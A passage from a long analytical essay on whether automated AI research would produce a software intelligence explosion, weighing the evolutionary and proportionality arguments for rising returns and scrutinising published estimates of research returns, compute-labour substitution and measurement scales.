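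Harder improvement past the measured range could keep progress from accelerating. Suppose a fifth of past efficiency gains came from human material, and this source ran out with nothing to replace it. The same research effort would then produce only four fifths as much progress, and an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.96. Acceleration requires an r above 1, so with r starting at 1.2, losing just over a sixth of the gains would be enough to end it.

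An Interconnects post argues that data is the hard part of AI research. On its account, researchers explore the data, build intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch, while AI systems are good at optimising narrow signals such as benchmark scores. In Tülu 3, an open project on the later stages of training, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. The post describes this as a lucky find that a researcher could not have reached by steadily improving a score. It also judged in 2025 that language models were not much better than people at choosing between two answers. If that remained true above human level, AI couldn't simply take over checking answers.

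In a comment under the post, a reader who thinks a rapid software-driven explosion is likely defended *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors that the post criticises. The scenario's largest speed-ups come only once AI is better than people at AI research as a whole, including the messy work with data. *AI 2027* also accounts for the difficulty of reaching that point, estimating that people working without AI would need about five years to get from AI that outperforms the best programmers to AI that outperforms the best researchers.

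This answers the claim that AI will only ever automate the easy parts. It doesn't answer the worry about material, because the AI would still need something to learn from after passing the best researchers. The commenter acknowledges that *AI 2027* "doesn't really argue" that the speed-ups continue well beyond the human range.

Cunningham and colleagues give a better reason for optimism. Filtering text may be a one-time gain, but developers can keep making new automatically scored practice tasks, and AI can help design them. Forethought warns, though, that producing good training material might take a lot of computing power, which past progress didn't need. In that case the material wouldn't run out, but each further gain would take more computing power, and β would rise smoothly.

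Automatic scoring works well for some tasks and badly for others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it plausible that AI could improve quickly at optimising algorithms, coding and much of mathematics, but slowly at things that are hard to score, such as vision or research taste. An AI that is superhuman only at the first group could keep making training cheaper without finding the larger ideas that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. They add that such an AI might find one of those ideas by accident while trying to raise a benchmark score, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

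As human examples and checks run out, improvement should usually get harder gradually, one task at a time. The difficulty would rise most sharply if laboratories had already made the easily scored improvements by the time their systems passed the best researchers, because most remaining improvements would then depend on judgements that no person could reliably make.

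## The view that improvement gets easier, or that nothing measured so far applies

Other writers think the exponents measured so far are too pessimistic a guide to returns above human level. Some argue that returns to better thinking rise past some threshold, so abler minds would find further improvement easier than people do. Others make the more radical claim that such minds would work so differently that evidence from research done by people would not apply to them. The argument for rising returns draws mainly on the evolution of humans from apes.

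### What evolution did to the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of the evolutionary argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Evolution makes a useful test because its method hardly changed while it was producing people. It worked by random mutation, recombination and selection throughout, with no innovation as large as sexual reproduction. Yudkowsky therefore treats evolution as a designer of fixed skill and checks whether its progress slowed.

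*Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, came about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came about 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. Human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Plotted against time, their size appears to follow a straight line or a slight upward curve. If each improvement had required ten times as much evolution as the last, the line would have flattened.

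Yudkowsky next argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little to the animal, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would favor using less energy and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

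He also argues that if each improvement in thinking had been much harder than the last, other species would have caught up. Chimpanzees would have had time to develop a simple form of language while our ancestors struggled to develop grammar. Many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, but humans are far ahead of other species in thinking.

One objection is that selection on brains may have been much stronger by then, since people compete with their wits far more than scorpions do. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure probably rose, perhaps by a lot, but replies that the mathematics of selection limits how far returns can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage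 has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750. So if the payoff from each brain mutation had collapsed, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

The last step in the argument is to consider a designer that improves itself. Evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation, whereas an AI could use each gain to search for the next one. Yudkowsky reasons that if an unchanging designer gets steady returns, one that improves should speed up. He adds that there is no known reason for further gains to become sharply harder just past human level.

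### What the fossil record implies about the exponent

The research law shows how much of this conclusion follows from the fossil evidence. If evolution is treated as constant research effort and brain size as a crude stand-in for A, straight-line growth in brain size means that β is 1, because dA/dt doesn't change as A rises. Closing the loop then gives a constant proportional growth rate if λ is 1, and a falling one if λ is below 1.

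An upward curve would put β below 1, which is more promising. But Yudkowsky himself says that rising selection pressure could explain the curve even if returns were strictly linear. His evidence therefore supports the claim that returns didn't collapse. It doesn't show that they rose or were high enough for acceleration.

The rest of the argument depends on how much research a better mind can do. The exponent φ, which relates research effort to A, measures this. Yudkowsky thinks that adding minds helps less than making them bigger or faster, and that improving their design helps most. He points out that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. If φ is well above 1, even β = 1 allows a strong acceleration. The fossils can't be used to measure φ, though, because the minds evolution produced did not design later ones.

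The record also covers only two doublings of brain size, a fourfold increase. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, which leave no fossils.

The evolutionary trend may also have ended at human level. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and human heads seem to have some room to grow before birth becomes impossible. Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains hasn't been strong in very recent evolution, and allows that the benefit of extra thinking may have levelled off. That could reflect what helps an animal have children and have no bearing on what helps a researcher, but it would still leave no evolutionary trend to extrapolate past human level.

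Another worry is that intelligence evolved through luck. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth might have been extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky answers with an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If a few lucky lockpickers open five very hard locks in five hours, the openings will tend to be spread across the whole period, however much the locks differ in difficulty. Very unlikely evolutionary steps should likewise be spread across life's history, and the last few million years are too small a part of that history to be likely to contain one. This makes luck a poor explanation for the move from ape to human, but it doesn't show how hard it is to go further.

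### Culture or brains

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, doubts that better brains explain most of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. According to AI Impacts, Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness as suggesting that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge built up over generations. On this account, the main reason people reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't is that people could draw on thousands of years of earlier discoveries.

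If that is right, the jump from ape to human was mostly a one-time gain. AI systems that learn from human text already have access to the knowledge humans have accumulated, so making them somewhat cleverer wouldn't produce a second such jump.

Yudkowsky replies that people may have barely begun to accumulate knowledge. They pass on skills slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy a skill exactly or run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also argues that if sharing knowledge were a threshold that people crossed once, it would be odd for the printing press to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, as it seems to have done. But he admits that going from no accumulation to a little might be worth more than going from a little to nearly perfect.

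Both sides can accept that the change in the brain was small. Heath, in *Harari vs. Henrich*, notes that *Homo erectus* appeared only about two million years ago, while ants have had 150 million years to develop specialised adaptations. Several complex human abilities are therefore very unlikely to have evolved separately and from scratch. A small modification to something that other primates already had is more plausible.

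Yudkowsky thinks that a small change with huge effects suggests high returns to better design. Hanson thinks the same change allowed culture to start, and that culture produced the rest of the effects. The difference matters for AI because only Yudkowsky's reading gives a reason to expect similar returns from the next small change. Hanson has said that his view would shift if he saw evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

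Culture also weakens Yudkowsky's reply about selection pressure. The formula limits how far the fitness advantage of each mutation can have fallen, but not how far its contribution to thinking fell. Yudkowsky concedes that the two need not fall together, for instance if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. Culture could have had the same effect, because as people had more to learn from others, a slightly better learner would have gained more. Brain mutations could then have kept spreading even while each one improved thinking less.

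### Evolution had other aims and other costs

Christiano replies, as described earlier, that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. In the passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he adds that evolution produced people only because what chimpanzees need overlaps with what makes people powerful. What evolution selects for also changes over time. A burst of progress may therefore mean that evolution had started to select for something new, and that returns were ordinary once it did.

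*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also contains an objection to this. Evolution was always optimising for fitness, and people have done extremely well by that measure, so in a sense evolution did miss a very valuable change for a long time. The commenter replies that evolution is short-sighted and culture is slow to improve fitness, while people optimise AI for usefulness. The question is then whether AI developers would overlook simple, powerful changes as evolution did. The commenter doubts that the answer would be much evidence about the speed of takeoff.

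Christiano's argument bears more on the level of the curve than on its slope. It is a reason to doubt that AI will make a jump like the one from apes to humans, but it is not a reason to think that returns fall past human level.

Evolution also can't plan ahead. It has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole design before building it. Yudkowsky concludes that any given improvement should be easier for engineers than for evolution, and therefore that evolution's success puts an upper limit on how hard the improvement is for engineers.

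This limit doesn't determine the difficulty exponent β, because β is a slope. Yudkowsky considers a case where engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. The engineers would be vastly faster than evolution at both stages, but they would find the second stage harder, whereas evolution found it much easier. He says this would astonish him, because people and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, and engineers who had built most of a brain should find the rest easy.

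That is a fair reason to doubt a sharp rise in difficulty just below human level, at least for developers who build something like an animal brain. It is weaker for language models, which learned to write essays and code without first matching an ape at handling objects. It doesn't apply above human level, where evolution has produced no example to compare with.

### Thresholds in the loop

Even with a smooth difficulty curve, progress can change abruptly when a feedback loop starts to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each time they pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the final pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. The multiplication factor, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced, had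 just passed 1, at 1.0006.

Anyone who had only charted the earlier readings would have expected the neutron level to settle again. Fermi predicted the climb because he understood how neutrons and uranium behave. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands minds that well, so the fact that past AI improvements leveled off is weak evidence that the next one will.

Such a threshold requires something to push r above 1. Yudkowsky suggests that more hardware could do it, because a better algorithm is worth more to a system with more computing power, just as a 1% saving is worth more to a large company than to a small one. He says he has very little way to estimate how likely this is.

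### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states what must be true for each generation of AI to design a better one without the gains dying away. The first AI to surpass people would be more intelligent than its creators by some ratio. If it can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same ratio, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches a system as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

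Small departures from the thesis have large effects. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one class of systems that people can start building, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He accepts that gradual improvement could get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, but expects intelligent designers to be able to jump to a different one.

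Chalmers's thesis is about the size of each step, while r also depends on how long each step takes. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.75 and the loop doesn't accelerate, but each generation can still be 10% better than the one before. Each step takes about 2% longer than the last, and by the time A has risen a hundredfold, a step takes two and a half times as long as at the start. So superintelligence could arrive with r below 1, and evidence for the thesis isn't necessarily evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Chalmers bases the speed of the process on a separate assumption, that the new systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains.

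His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper criticises this support as too brief. Whether differences among people can predict anything about more intelligent minds is a separate question. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent.

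That comparison needs a scale for intelligence, and nobody has one. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, and he asks only for a scale that fits ordinary intuitions. The research law avoids part of the problem by measuring A in units of computing power, but forecasters face it again when they convert A into research ability.

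In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher trains teachers better than any who now exist, they train even better ones, and the result is a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better, and because human brains have limited capacity. An AI designer, unlike a teacher, can change the system that does the learning. But the parody illustrates how a process can look self-improving while its gains shrink at each step.

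### Data from researchers who couldn't change

The commenter who compared takeoff to COVID-19 takes the more radical position in the comments on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, and thinks takeoff depends on a hidden "cognitive factor of production" that only AI can increase much. An AI might learn from fewer experiments, and might also train itself in skills that have no immediate use but build on one another, as basic science does, and produce something far more effective "a million steps later". The commenter adds that if AI could also build up theory far faster than people, several more years of human progress would be "utterly uninformative" about what so much extra theory could do for AI design.

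Past research effort rose mainly because laboratories added people and chips. The quality of the researchers' brains hardly changed, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody can hire a researcher with three times the cranial volume. Past data therefore can't show the effect of better brains on research.

But some of what makes AI researchers unusual would not change the exponents. Copying a trained researcher saves years of schooling, and running without sleep adds hours to the day, but each boosts research effort only once and leaves r unchanged. The commenter's self-taught skills, by contrast, would keep accumulating, so each improvement in AI could further raise the quality of its research.

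That possibility makes φ unknown, but the measured exponents still show how large φ would have to be, because acceleration requires φ times r to exceed 1. If r is 0.75 in human research, φ has to be above 1.33, and if r is 0.5, φ has to be above 2. The measurements lose this use only if superhuman researchers also change β, by finding kinds of improvement that human research never approached. Thorstad's claim that fishing-out is a property of the problem, whoever is searching, counts against that, though perhaps not decisively, since a mind that can see more of a problem may have more places to search.

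Yudkowsky's position is less extreme than the commenter's. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why Moore's law should continue on the same schedule after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to need 18 months to develop its next generation of chips. He argued that the trend depended on human engineers and would change if they did. He compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of predicting a new policy's effects from past relationships when the policy changes the behaviour that produced them.

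His remedy is to estimate the difficulty of the problem separately from the speed of the people working on it, which means that he does use human data. He claims that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could only have made slower-than-exponential progress. That would be true if research effort had stayed constant. But it grew. With effort doubling every year and r at 0.75, human researchers get steady exponential progress, and the same exponents prevent acceleration once AI takes over on a fixed stock of chips. (For chips themselves, r was far above 1, so Yudkowsky's conclusion survives.)

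### Whether the uninformative view can be wrong

If no measurement of human research can count against the view, it has to be tested another way. The clearest test would be an AI that had plainly gained one of the abilities the commenter lists. For example, it might need a tenth as many experiments as the best human researchers to reach an equally good design, and this advantage might keep growing. If progress still sped up only as much as the old exponents predict for a larger human workforce, the hidden factor would exist but make no special difference. Results from today's partly automated laboratories are evidence only to the extent that their AI systems have begun to increase such a factor, which the commenter expects early human-level AI not to do.

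Repeated failure to take off would also be evidence, but it would accumulate slowly. The commenter accepts that each failure makes a takeoff somewhat less likely. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about AI systems that search more designs, or search them more intelligently, than any before them. He suggests Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. After n failures, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If fifty such advances had passed without a takeoff, the rule would give the next one about a 2% chance of producing one, but it would give about a 50% chance that at least one of the next fifty would.

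These numbers depend on what counts as an attempt. The chance per attempt is tiny if a forecaster counts every new model, and large if only major changes of method count. The rule also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but if there is a threshold, later systems are closer to it and so more likely to cross it.

If AI never gains a factor that people couldn't increase, the commenter expects progress to be slow enough for AI companies to buy a hundred times more computing power before superintelligence arrives, with methods still following existing trends. If AI does gain one, software alone can lead to takeoff. But the commenter gives no date for that and no way to estimate one from what laboratories can measure now.

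Not knowing the returns might still be a reason to expect faster progress. Yudkowsky argues that a clever agent seeks out unexpected opportunities and ignores unexpected bad investments, so surprises should on average raise its returns. This holds for options the agent can decline, but not for obstacles such as experiments that turn out to need far more computing power than expected. He also objects to confident forecasts based on a chosen comparison, such as Hanson's prediction that the world economy would next start doubling every week to every month, and says his own model gives only a rough direction.

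If the returns to human research don't predict the returns to superhuman research, high estimates are as uninformative as low ones. A forecaster who dismisses an r of 0.5 as evidence against a takeoff for this reason can't cite an r of 1.2 as evidence for one.

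## What past AI progress measures, and in what units

Forecasters on all sides of this debate quote measured values of r, even when they doubt that those values will hold for superhuman researchers. Most of the values come from a short calculation on past growth rates. The result depends heavily on how forecasters count research effort, how much progress they attribute to computing power, and which scale they use to measure progress.

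### From growth rates to r

On a steady path, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The division is easy. But AI research uses both people and chips, so the forecaster first has to combine them into one measure of effort, usually with a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

E = K^p · L^(1−p)

Here K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and p is a weight between 0 and 1. The growth rate of effort is then a weighted average of the growth rates of K and L.

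Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collects the group's work on this subject, including a November 2025 article that makes the calculation for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. The growth rates below are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, A | 3.0-fold | 1.10 |
| Computing power, K | 3.7-fold | 1.30 |
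| Staff, L | 2.3-fold | 0.85 |

The weight on computing power comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, on the theory that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing power for research and $700 million on salaries, so computing power's share was 59%. A fuller count that includes employees' equity gives about 75%. The article uses the midpoint, 0.67.

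growth rate of effort = 0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.10 / 1.15 = 0.96

This value applies to a company that keeps buying chips. With a fixed stock of chips, better AI adds only to labour, so each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^0.33, a 26% increase. The exponent φ, which relates research effort to A, is therefore 0.33 instead of 1. Acceleration requires φ times r to exceed 1, and here the product is 0.32.

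Estimating r by dividing growth rates can mislead when progress is not on a steady path. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho prove that the method works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, but say it can go wrong when λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, which has the best records of any program they study, division gives a value of r almost three times as large as a full statistical fit does.

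### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimate r in four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of distinct authors who published on each. Forethought starts from their results and adjusts them for AI. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, had already compared his own estimates with those of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in public comments.

| Source | What improved | Period | Central r | Range |
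|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computing power to train image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Practice that an AI needs to learn Atari games | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
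| Forethought | Algorithms of all kinds | Several decades | 4 | None given |
| Forethought | AI software while chips increase | Recent | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software on fixed chips | Recent | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson | AI software on fixed chips, projected to 2030 | Starts from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | Leading language models | Recent | 1.5 | None given |
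| Epoch AI | OpenAI's language models | 2022–2025 | 0.96 | See above |

The central values mostly lie above 1, but nearly all the ranges include it. Among the measured fields, only the range for SAT solvers excludes 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues had no direct measure of how fast the solvers improved, so they inferred a doubling time of two years from Moore's law and another paper's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

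Forethought's value of 4 is even rougher. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and Forethought divided the first rate by the second. It advises treating the result with great caution.

The estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI points out that the threshold of 1 is exact only when A is the cost of running an AI. The image recognition data measure the cost of training, and the Atari data measure how much practice a system needs. So an r of 1.4 for image recognition doesn't by itself imply acceleration.

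### Headcounts in place of effort

Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort, because a newcomer who publishes once counts as much as the inventor of a major method. The choice of field also affects the estimate of r, since a narrow count usually grows much faster than a broad one when a subject is new, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimate.

Ideas also cross between fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique from image recognition that lets information skip layers of a network. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who invented that technique. The OpenAI estimate has the same weakness, because it covers only OpenAI's staff and chips, while the company also uses ideas from universities. Effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in the leading companies, so a broader count would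 give a higher r.

Fast progress might cause some of the growth in authors as well as result from it, because researchers move into fields that already look promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor but found nothing suitable.

### How two forecasters reached different numbers

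Davidson starts from the image recognition value of r, 1.4, and adjusts it in steps. Davidson judges that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of running efficiency, because it lets a lab train a more capable model, so r becomes 2.8. Methods applied after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, raise it to about 4. Davidson then lowers it to 3 because part of past progress came from growth in computing power, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The two reductions described earlier, for the fixed scale of hardware and for progress towards the ceiling, bring it to 1.7 and then 1.2.

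Davidson assumes r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Davidson chose this range by judging how wrong the chain of adjustments might be, rather than estimating it from a data set.

Greenblatt estimates directly from language models that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and computing power fourfold. Staff numbers triple, but Greenblatt counts this as only a 1.6-fold rise in labour, because new hires are weaker on average and people duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work 2.5 times more slowly, which implies a weight of 0.4 on computing power.

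From these figures Greenblatt first concluded that doubling AI labour would multiply software progress by 2.3, or by 1.56 if researchers with a tenth of the chips worked three times more slowly. His test was whether the multiplier exceeded 2, so 2.3 meant acceleration and 1.56 meant a slowdown. These multipliers are not values of r, though people sometimes quote them beside Davidson's 1.7 as if all three were.

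The formula was also wrong. Another commenter noticed that its answer depended on the period that the growth figures covered. The same growth rates give 2.3 when measured over one year and 3.5 when measured over two. The correct calculation is

r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) = 1.5

With chips held fixed, φ is 0.6, so the product is 0.9 and progress slows. Greenblatt accepted this correction but also accepted Davidson's argument that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour, which raises φ to 1.2 and the product to 1.8. The forecast changed from acceleration to slowdown and back without any new data.

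### The assumption that matters most

The corrected formula shows how far each assumption moves the result. Each row below changes one of Greenblatt's figures and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Greenblatt's figure | Changed to | φ × r on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | 0.90 |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.79 |
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3.5-fold | 4-fold | 0.99 |
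| Yearly growth in labour | 1.6-fold | 3-fold, the raw headcount | 0.62 |
| Doublings of AI labour per doubling of A | 1 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Weight on computing power | 0.4 | 0.67, as for OpenAI | 0.38 |
| Weight on computing power | 0.4 | 0 | 2.67 |

The weight on computing power affects the result most. Raising it from 0 to 0.67 cuts the result by a factor of seven. A higher weight both makes past effort grow faster, which lowers r, and leaves AI labour with a smaller share of future effort, which lowers φ. The number of doublings of labour per doubling of A has the second-largest effect. The growth rate of software, which researchers have studied far more than the other two, has the smallest.

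The two most important assumptions have the least evidence. Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 came from guesses and a few poll questions, and OpenAI's 0.67 came from one company's budget in one year.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that doubling labour raises effort by the same percentage however few chips each researcher has. Economists describe alternatives by their elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can largely make up for scarce chips with more labour. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually adds almost nothing without more chips.

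If chips and labour are complements, software progress has a maximum speed that no amount of AI labour can exceed. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example in which the elasticity of substitution is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If chips and labour start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.67 would limit the speed-up to 4 times, and one of 0.91 to about 1,000 times. Davidson quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate of the true value.

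Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well chips can substitute for research staff, using records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of chips and staff for its research. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If chips and staff were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff, to keep staff from becoming the bottleneck.

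The companies didn't do that, so Whitfill and Wu found that chips and labour were substitutes, with an elasticity of about 2.6 in the first version of their analysis. They then measured computing power as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was about −0.1. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate was well within the margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

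Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version with large experiments, but it changes their views only a little. They had no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they estimated it by multiplying the computing power that went into each company's published models by a constant ratio from OpenAI's 2024 accounts. Using a constant ratio holds the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the quantities they study.

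A reader calculated that their figures would value OpenAI's research computing at around $30 million, in a period when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in a single year. An undercount doesn't affect the elasticity if the data miss the same proportion over time. But a gap that large suggests the data missed a lot of the companies' research.

Past AI progress gives some reason to doubt that chips and researchers are strong complements. The number of chips per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude, and if research needed the two in fixed proportions, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so against the version that counts large experiments, because the number of those has hardly grown.

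### Cheaper experiments

Those who expect acceleration often reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of a future in which anyone with a laptop can train a system the size of GPT-3, so researchers keep running more experiments on the same chips.

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, this reply makes almost no difference. If better software will reduce the compute each experiment needs, it did so in the past too, so past research effort grew faster than the growth in chips alone suggests. With Greenblatt's figures, φ rises from 0.6 to 1, but r falls from 1.5 to 0.94, so their product only rises from 0.90 to 0.94. Applying the correction to both past and future always moves the product closer to 1 but never past it.

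The reply matters much more if labour and chips are complements. The maximum speed then depends on how many experiments the chips can run, so the limit rises if better software keeps increasing that number. But this works only if useful experiments can stay the same size. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, and laboratories use every gain in efficiency to train larger models, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. A laboratory could avoid this by not enlarging its models for a while.

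### Whether r stayed constant

Estimating r from past data treats it as constant over the period. This assumption can't be tested with the data, because Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for the whole period for each of the four fields in the table. That average can be the same whether r held steady or started high and ended low.

The research law has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant), so fitting it takes at least four readings of A, and testing for a change takes more. The readings must also come from periods when effort and efficiency moved differently, so a longer record may add little. American productivity has 66 years of usable data, but it rose so closely in step with the number of researchers that Erdil and colleagues count the data as worth about three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect at all.

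The image recognition estimate relies on one average, which only weakly constrains the separate exponents. The 90% range is 0.3 to 6.0 for λ and 0.2 to 4.1 for β. The central values, 1.4 and 1.0, are close to the pair behind the 17-month forecast by Chan and colleagues. They depend a good deal on the broad initial guess, centred on 1, that the statistical method needs when it has only one observation.

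A change in β could also go unnoticed for years. Suppose effort doubles every year, λ is 0.6, and β suddenly rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Growth would slow gradually, because a higher β takes effect only as A rises. After two years, A would have doubled 2.0 times, compared with 2.4 times under the old exponent. The best estimate of the doubling time for language models ranges from five to 14 months, which allows between 1.7 and 4.8 doublings in two years. That range is too wide to reveal the change in β, even though the change would turn future acceleration into a slowdown.

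Forethought argues for a constant r partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen smoothly with cumulative production over several decades and several orders of magnitude. This is reasonable evidence that such curves can be stable, though it comes more from manufacturing than from research. Forethought says its choice of formula is one of the more plausible places where a mistake could overturn its analysis.

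### Changing the scale

All of these estimates depend on how researchers measure AI progress. Forecasters who replaced A with its square, its square root or a benchmark score would get different exponents from the same history.

Suppose a forecaster uses a score S equal to A^k. Each percentage gain in A becomes k times as large a percentage gain in S. Substituting into the research law gives

growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β/k)

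The difficulty exponent changes from β to β/k, so r changes from λ/β to kλ/β. Research effort is unchanged, but it now relates to S through the exponent φ/k. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r changes from 1.2 to 1.2k.

| | Scored as A | Scored as A² | Scored as √A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Exponent from score to research effort, φ | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
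| φ × r | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Progress accelerates on all three scales, even though r is well below 1 on one of them. The threshold of 1 for r alone applies only on a scale where φ is 1.

This explains part of the difference between Davidson and Greenblatt. Davidson counts the extra value of more capable models in r, by doubling it from 1.4 to 2.8, while the correction to Greenblatt's estimate counts it in φ. Either method is fine, but a forecaster who used both Davidson's 2.8 and Greenblatt's doubled φ would count the same benefit twice.

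### Why the whole loop doesn't depend on the score

The product stays the same for any score that rises whenever A rises, not just for powers of A. The argument needs two elasticities. The returns to research are the percentage gain in the score from 1% more cumulative effort. The exponent φ is the percentage gain in effort from a 1% higher score. Multiplying them gives

(% change in score / % change in cumulative effort) × (% change in new effort / % change in score)

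The change in score cancels, which leaves the extra research effort that comes from 1% more past effort. Disagreement about whether one model is twice as capable as another therefore doesn't affect this quantity.

The units cancel only if both elasticities use the same capability score over the same range, and forecasters rarely have two such estimates. Davidson's first factor comes from image recognition, while the second comes from small machine-learning experiments and from differences in productivity among people. If a doubling of capability means something different in each source, the product contains an error that can't be detected from either factor alone.

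### Bends that come from the scale

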